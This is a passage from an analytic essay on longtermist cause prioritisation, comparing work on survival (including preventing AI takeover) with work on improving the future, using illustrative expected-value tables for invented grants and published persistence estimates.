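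The example of the badly run world assumes that a world that narrowly avoids catastrophe will also have worse prospects. The commenter Larks argued that the reverse could be true. Competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous, but it has also been one of the main causes of human progress, so a world that narrowly avoids catastrophe might be a competitive one with excellent prospects, while a safer world under a single power might have worse ones. MacAskill accepted the historical point, with caveats, but doubted that it would hold after advanced AI, when societies would no longer differ much in scientific and economic progress.

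MacAskill argued that most people badly want to live, so a high risk to survival would require a major failure of rationality. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that such failures are normal for anything that requires foresight. Another reader pointed out that no such failure is needed if each company expects a rival to build dangerous AI anyway. If they are right, survival is more neglected than MacAskill assumes.

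Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that improving the future is much less tractable than reducing existential risk, because long-term paths are complex, evidence is lacking and reliable interventions are hard to identify. MacAskill replies that work on AI takeover looked equally hopeless a decade earlier and became tractable once people had built the field. That is encouraging, but it is only one favourable precedent, and he chose it in hindsight. Building a field also takes time, and Forethought says the work looks better if advanced AI is at least three years away.

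### Applying the split to AI

Preventing an AI takeover is the standard example of work that changes the probability of reaching a particular stable state. A single company can fund some of this work, such as AI safety research, without anyone's permission. Rights for digital minds and rules for dividing up space usually need legislation, often in many countries at once. Some of these questions will also arise so late in the transition that AI systems could do most of the thinking about them. Forethought accepts that this greatly reduces the value of working on them now, but thinks the work could be very valuable even after a 90 per cent reduction.

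The two aims sometimes conflict. Forethought imagines a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from engineered viruses this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would make all of the future 5 per cent worse by locking in authoritarian control. If a future with neither extinction nor the government is worth 100 units, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Maxipok still recommends the government, because it counts the 1 unit gained by preventing extinction but not the 5 lost by making the future worse. The government would be the better choice only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent. For AI, the equivalent would be a single authority that prevented takeover by controlling all advanced systems, and the risk of takeover could well be above that threshold.

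A reform can also affect both which stable state is reached and how good that state is. Ben West warned that giving rights to digital minds could quickly disempower humans, because the digital minds would vastly outnumber them. Someone campaigning for those rights might then improve a future that humans direct while making that future less likely. JackM, another commenter, replied that a world full of happy digital minds would be a flourishing one whoever was in charge. On that view there is no trade-off, because the future that becomes more likely is also good.

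A more cautious kind of reform aims to postpone permanent decisions until people can make better ones. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on acquiring resources beyond Earth, and clauses that make treaties on space and digital minds lapse unless governments renew them. Today's campaigners can support these measures without knowing which allocation of space resources would be best.

Even the worst state in the table could be improved. Forethought wants developers to choose goals for AI that would produce a good future even if it disempowered humanity. Raising the value of the takeover state from 0 to 5 would gain 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 unit, as much as the campaign for digital minds under shared government.

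### The line moves with the division into states

MacAskill puts preventing a small group from seizing power under the heading of Flourishing, but Forethought also gives a permanent global dictatorship as an example of an existential catastrophe. In the three-state table, the campaign against dictatorship works by changing probabilities. If we use only two states, takeover and no takeover, then no takeover has a probability of 0.8 and an average value of 45. The campaign raises that average to 46 without changing the probability, so it works by changing a value. The gain is 0.8 units either way.

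The same applies to a better constitution. Suppose shared government is equally likely to have a constitution that protects digital minds, worth 80 units, or one that doesn't, worth 40. The average is 60, as in the table. A campaign that makes the protective constitution 55 per cent likely raises the average to 62. If shared government counts as one state, with a probability of 0.5, the campaign improves that state and gains 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 unit. If the two constitutions count as separate states, the campaign moves 2.5 percentage points of probability to the protective one and gains 0.025 × 40 = 1.0 unit.

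At one extreme, the whole future counts as a single state with a probability of 1, so actions can change only its value. At the other, each complete history of the world is a separate state with a fixed value, so actions can change only probabilities. The table shows how four kinds of AI work move between the categories.

| Work | States are "civilisation exists" and "doesn't" | States are "humans direct the future" and "don't" | Each constitution and each division of space is a state |
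|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI takeover | Changes value | Changes probability | Changes probability |
| Preventing a human dictatorship | Changes value | Changes value | Changes probability |
| Rights for digital minds | Changes value | Mostly changes value | Changes probability |
| Fairer shares of space | Changes value | Changes value | Changes probability |

The ratio of 36 also depends on which futures count as survival. Suppose that 19 of the 20 percentage points of risk are AI takeovers that lead to a civilisation worth nothing. If we count those futures as survival, because a civilisation exists, Surviving rises to 99 per cent and Flourishing falls to about 8.1 per cent. The world is the same and its expected value is still 8 per cent, but the ratio rises from 36 to about 1,130. Forethought avoids this by counting a future as survival only if its value differs from zero by more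 than 0.1 per cent of the best feasible value, and says that it doesn't want to win the argument by reclassifying work on takeover.

Participants in the symposium drew this distinction differently. Moorhouse put the chance that intelligent life from Earth goes extinct this century at much less than 1 per cent, partly because surviving AI systems would count as intelligent life. Colbourn put it at 90 per cent, on the view that such systems would not count as life that matters morally. Riche argued that increasing the value of futures in which we survive is a way of reducing existential risk, so the real choice is between preventing extinction and giving AI the right goals.

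### What an improvement needs in order to count

How long an effect lasts does not depend on where we draw the line between changing which stable state is reached and improving that state. In the example of the two constitutions, the gain of 1.0 unit assumes that the protection for digital minds lasts as long as shared government does. Suppose instead that shared government lasts a million years, but that each year voters have a 2 per cent chance of repealing the protection if it is in force and a 2 per cent chance of adopting it if it is not. The difference the campaign makes then fades at 4 per cent a year and lasts 25 years on average. If value accrues evenly over time, the gain is 25 millionths of a unit.

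An improvement within a stable state therefore has to be persistent itself. This suggests treating two outcomes as separate stable states exactly when the difference between them would last. Two constitutions that nobody will ever amend are separate states, but two tax rates that parliaments change every few years are not. Every lasting improvement is then a move from one stable state to another, and other improvements can be treated like those from ordinary charity, with the usual hazard rates.

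In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised much the same doubt as Tarsney, that changes to values and institutions are more likely to wash out than the effects of preventing extinction, unless some event locks the changes in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. Neither based his judgement on a model.

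If Mogensen's doubt is right, it also weakens the case for preventing an AI takeover, since the AI would probably leave a civilisation behind. Forethought concludes that someone who thinks only extinction has lasting effects should try to ensure that some civilisation descended from ours survives, and that this aim would not give them a reason to work on aligning AI.

Forethought also requires that a lasting effect change the expected value of the future in a predictable direction, so a permanent constitution that is as likely to do harm as good doesn't count.

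A reform can have a lasting effect even after it is gone. In the symposium, MacAskill compared this to billiards, because a decision today can affect a later event that locks in the outcome. Suppose a country passes a law protecting digital minds in 2027, and its effect fades by 4 per cent a year. About 70 per cent of that effect remains if drafting of a permanent constitution begins in 2036. If having the law in force would raise the chance of protection in the constitution by five percentage points, the campaign gains about 0.7 units, even if the new constitution replaces the law the following year.

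## How far the classification changes expected-value estimates

Instead of campaigning for the digital-minds law, a donor might feed people this year, or pay someone to work on the permanent constitution directly. Which of these does the most good depends heavily on what the AI transition does to earlier effects. Three invented grants, all costing the same, show how heavily:

- Grant A provides 20 units of benefit at once, as emergency food aid might.
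- Grant B achieves a reform now, worth 1 unit for each year that it makes a difference.
- Grant C pays for work on the rules that will apply after the transition. It raises the chance of a better set of rules by one in 10,000, and the better set is worth 1 unit a year more than the alternative.

The inputs are the starting values of the formula with two nullification rates. The nullification rate before AI is 2 per cent a year, the arrival hazard is 10 per cent, and the yearly value is the same before and after the transition. After the transition, the nullification rate, r2, either stays at 2 per cent or falls to one in a million. Grant C's effect begins at the transition and lasts 1/r2 years on average, so it is worth 10^−4/r2. The figures for all three grants are illustrative.

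| What the transition does | τ | r2 | Grant A | Grant B | Grant C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.02 | 20 | 50 | 0.005 | B |
| Cancels only | 0 | 0.02 | 20 | 8.3 | 0.005 | A |
| Cancels and fixes | 0 | 10^−6 | 20 | 8.3 | 100 | C |
| Fixes only | 1 | 10^−6 | 20 | 830,000 | 100 | B |

Each grant is the best choice in at least one case. Grant A is worth the same in every case because its benefits arrive before AI can affect them, while B's value varies 100,000-fold and C's 20,000-fold. Which grant is best in each case depends partly on the sizes chosen. If A provided 60 units, it would also beat B in the "neither" case. The lead-paint grant behaves like B, with 20 units for each year of full effect, so it could be worth from about 167 units to 17 million.

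### A small credence in the most persistent case

Nobody can be sure which row of the table is right. Suppose the donor thinks AI will probably either leave laws alone or cancel them, and gives the fixes-only case just a 1 per cent chance.

| Case | Credence | Contribution to B | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 25 | 0.003 |
| Cancels only | 30% | 2.5 | 0.002 |
| Cancels and fixes | 19% | 1.6 | 19 |
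| Fixes only | 1% | 8,333 | 1 |
| Expected value | 100% | about 8,360 | about 20 |

More than 99 per cent of B's expected value comes from the fixes-only case, which the donor considers very unlikely. If the donor put the other 99 per cent of their credence on the cancels-only case, B would still be worth about 8,300. A would then be the better choice only if the donor's credence in the fixes-only case were below about one in 71,000.

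Most arguments about AI are too weak to settle a question like that. An excellent argument that AI is normal technology might persuade the donor to move 20 percentage points from "cancels only" to "neither", which would add about 8 units to B, or 0.1 per cent. An argument that persuaded the donor to halve the 1 per cent would remove more than 4,000 units from B.

A tiny carry-through that is certain has the same effect on expected value as a small credence in full carry-through. If AI is sure to fix in place whatever laws exist afterwards and τ is 0.01, grant B is again worth about 8,300. Grant C is worth more than B in the cancels-and-fixes case only if τ is below about 0.0001, so "cancels" there has to mean almost perfect cancellation.

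Moral uncertainty can distort an average in a similar way. Tarsney points out that if people average over moral theories, a theory that assigns astronomical value to the far future can outweigh all the others even when people give it very low credence. Philosophers disagree about whether averaging is the right response to moral uncertainty.

### Uncertainty about the rate after AI

The fixes-only row uses a single rate of one in a million. If r2 instead lies in the range guessed earlier for a locked-in state (10^−12 to 10^−5, with every power of ten equally likely), the lowest rates again account for most of the average duration.

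About 90 per cent of that average comes from rates between 10^−12 and 10^−11. Extending the range down to 10^−13 raises the average almost ninefold, while extending it up to 10^−4 lowers it by an eighth. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the guess about how stable the most stable lock-ins are, and even good evidence that lock-ins are sometimes fragile would hardly change it.

A finite horizon, a date after which nothing counts, removes this problem. The table gives B's value in the fixes-only case with and without a horizon. Tarsney uses the 500-million-year horizon for a civilisation that stays on Earth.

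| Rate after the transition | No cut-off | 500 million years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 830,000 | 830,000 | 830 |
| 3 × 10^−9 (median of the range) | 260 million | 210 million | 830 |
| Average over the whole range | 52 billion | 210 million | 830 |

Using the median rate gives almost the same estimate as using the full range of rates when the cut-off is 500 million years. With a cut-off at 1,000 years, the exact rate hardly matters, because a state with any of these rates would almost certainly last that long.

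The calculations also assume that a low rate stays low. Suppose a locked-in order has a yearly rate of one in a million, except during one decade of crisis in each millennium, when the rate returns to 2 per cent. The reform's effect then lasts roughly 5,000 years instead of a million, and B is worth about 4,000 units in the fixes-only case. Evidence that a regime would be very stable in normal times is therefore of little use for estimating its long-run value unless it also covers the crises.

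### Capping the horizon

Some published models leave out the far future. Rethink Priorities released a tool in 2023 that compares global health, animal welfare and work to reduce existential risk on one scale. Because the further future is so uncertain, the tool by default ignores everything after 1,000 years and assumes that Earth's capacity limits the population until then. Users can extend the period.

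The next table applies two cut-offs, counted from today, to grants B and C. Grant A is worth 20 in every cell.

| Case | B, no cut-off | B, 1,000 years | B, 100 years | C, no cut-off | C, 1,000 years | C, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 43 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Cancels only | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Cancels and fixes | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
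| Fixes only | 830,000 | 830 | 85 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

Grant C no longer wins in any row. It beats A only over horizons longer than about 220,000 years, even when AI makes the new rules extremely stable. Grant B still wins when its effect carries over, but a small credence in that outcome is no longer enough to favour it. If the only alternative is "cancels only", B needs a 1.4 per cent chance of the fixes-only case to match A over a 1,000-year horizon, and about 15 per cent over a 100-year horizon.

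A cut-off works this way only as a fixed rule, which amounts to certainty that nothing after a particular date matters. A donor who is only 99 per cent sure that no effect outlasts a millennium has to include the other 1 per cent, which raises B's value in the fixes-only case from 830 to about 9,200.

A 2023 Rethink Priorities comparison estimates the value of reducing existential risk when only people alive in the next 120 to 180 years are counted, with population and quality of life roughly at today's levels. It compares existing charities with twelve hypothetical $100 million projects that differ in how much risk they remove and how likely they are to backfire. The results are in healthy years of life gained per $1,000, with animals' welfare converted to a human scale.

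| Work | Years gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Bed nets against malaria | 19 |
| Most cautious risk project | 13 |
| Project that removes 1.6 hundredths of a percentage point of risk per $1 billion | 188 |
| Project that removes 7.2 hundredths of a percentage point per $1 billion | 844 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight on hens | 73 |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' weight on hens | 1,132 |

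None of the plausible risk projects has the astronomical lead that longer horizons produce. Rankings depend instead on how much risk a project can remove and how much weight people give to hens, neither of which depends on what the AI transition preserves. If donors also dislike the chance that their money does harm, projects that would have a 45 per cent chance of raising risk if they had any effect become worse than doing nothing, while those with a 10 per cent chance keep a positive value if the aversion is mild.

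### Ignoring very small probabilities

Tarsney's rough test for reliance on tiny probabilities, which discards the very best and worst outcomes, also applies to the three grants. For the donor who puts 1 per cent on "fixes only" and 99 per cent on "cancels only", discarding about the best 0.8 per cent of outcomes removes Grant B's lead over A. In the cancels-and-fixes case, discarding about the best one in 23,000 removes Grant C's lead.

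Someone who ignores chances below one in 1,000 would therefore still choose B but would drop C. Someone who ignores chances below 1 per cent would choose A. B's lead is far less fragile than the one in Tarsney's cautious example, but it depends on a chance close to those that some people find uncomfortably small. Bernard warns that anyone who relied entirely on the hope that aligned AI will bring lasting safety would have to accept decisions driven by chances below 1 per cent.

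The rule has to apply to the grant's outcomes as a whole. Otherwise, a donor could divide the fixes-only case into a hundred variants, each with a different government writing the code, and dismiss each as a one-in-10,000 possibility.

Splitting the budget also limits the influence of the most persistent case. With the credences in the earlier table, the donor could give 51 per cent of the money to B, 30 per cent to A and 19 per cent to C, so that each case controls a share equal to its probability. A donor who maximised expected value would instead give everything to B until its returns fell.

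Large donors now use models to choose such splits. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that divides donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its model includes uncertainty about AI, along with time discounting, attitudes to risk and ways of combining ethical views. A later Rethink Priorities post, *Cross-Cause Fund*, reports that the first round distributed more than $700,000 using the split the model recommended.

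### When the inputs move together

As before, multiplying the average τ by the average of 1/r2 gives a misleading estimate. With the credences in the earlier mixture, the estimate for B is about 85,000, ten times the correct value.

The yearly value after the transition, v2, may have an even larger effect. With 1 per cent credence in "fixes only" and the rest in "cancels only", B falls behind A if a year of the reform is worth less than about 1/700 as much after the transition as before it. A drop that large is quite likely for the lead-paint ban, since builders may no longer want lead paint, but much less likely for a law that protects digital minds.

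Tarsney expects some helpful correlations between the inputs to his model. A civilisation stable enough to have a low r may also settle space quickly and support many people around each star, which would make his estimates too low. But Rethink Priorities points out that a correlation could just as easily reverse a conclusion. If projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest through space, reducing existential risk could have a hugely negative expected value. The Rethink Priorities tool would miss this because it draws each input independently.

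Simulations can also be unstable when rare outcomes dominate. The tool draws 150,000 samples of each input, and with a long horizon its estimates for existential risk work switch between positive and negative from one run to the next. They stabilize only after billions of samples. Grant C would make a difference in only about 15 of 150,000 samples. The tool also can't compare grants like B and C because it leaves out work to improve institutions or to extend moral concern to more beings.

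### Published estimates of persistence

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán tests how the duration of an intervention's effect changes its value. He extends Thorstad's model of extinction risk, measuring time in years instead of centuries. He uses "persistence" to mean how many years an action keeps the risk down, not how long its benefits last. A safety law might lower the risk for only five years, but if it prevents extinction in that time, people could benefit for thousands of years.

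In his worked example, extinction risk is about 0.22 per cent a year for a century and 0.01 per cent a year afterwards, and the world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. The expected future is then worth 5,117 years like the present one. Halving the risk for the first five years raises this to 5,145, a gain of about 29 years.

He also calculates the value of removing one ten-thousandth of the yearly risk under several assumptions. In the table, "perils" stands for the time of perils, and "cubic" means that value grows with the cube of time. The unit is one year of the world as it is now.

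| Years the reduction lasts | Constant risk, constant value | Perils, constant value | Constant risk, cubic value | Perils, cubic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 0.07 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 0.34 | 55,000 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.09 | 3.4 | 550,000 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 33 | 1.3 million |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 98 | 2.0 million |

If a year of human life always has the same value, a five-year reduction in risk is worth about 18 times as much when the danger later falls as when it doesn't. If that value grows cubically, the reduction is worth about 160,000 times as much. So the assumption about what happens to risk after a dangerous period matters most to people who expect the future to be very large.

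Risk reductions that last longer are also worth more, but the gains diminish. Muñoz Morán writes that value increases by up to 30-fold, but the first column of his figures rises about 440-fold. Extending the reduction from one year to 50 multiplies its value almost fiftyfold in every column. Under the perils pattern, extending it from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by only about half, because most of the danger has passed by then. A second dangerous period lowers the value of a five-year reduction by about a fifth, so the estimates don't depend on AI being the last serious threat.

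Muñoz Morán suggests that persistence is unlikely to exceed 50 years, since politics and technology change and someone else would probably take similar action eventually. These are the same two reasons an ordinary reform stops making a difference. He offers the limit as a hypothesis, and his figures don't include a mechanism, such as AI enforcement, that could extend persistence beyond it.

### Comparisons that don't depend on the longest futures

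Some results for the three grants don't depend on any view about million-year institutions. If laws keep changing at 2 per cent a year after AI, B beats A when τ is above 0.28. A donor might be able to estimate, perhaps from past revolutions, whether more than about a quarter of a reform's effect will survive, but no evidence could distinguish a credence of one in 50,000 from one in 100,000.

The forecast of when AI arrives can also settle the choice between A and B. If the arrival hazard is below 3 per cent a year (a median more than 23 years away), B is worth more than 20 units before the transition, so it beats A whether or not AI cancels the reform. If the median is six years away, B is worth only 7.4 units before the transition, and whether it beats A depends on what survives.

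To match Grant A, Grant C would have to make the better rules 40 percentage points more likely if nobody can lock in the rules after AI. If the rules are locked in but the donor counts only the next 1,000 years, two percentage points would be enough. That is 200 times the effect assumed for C, but a small group that helped to draft the rules might achieve it.
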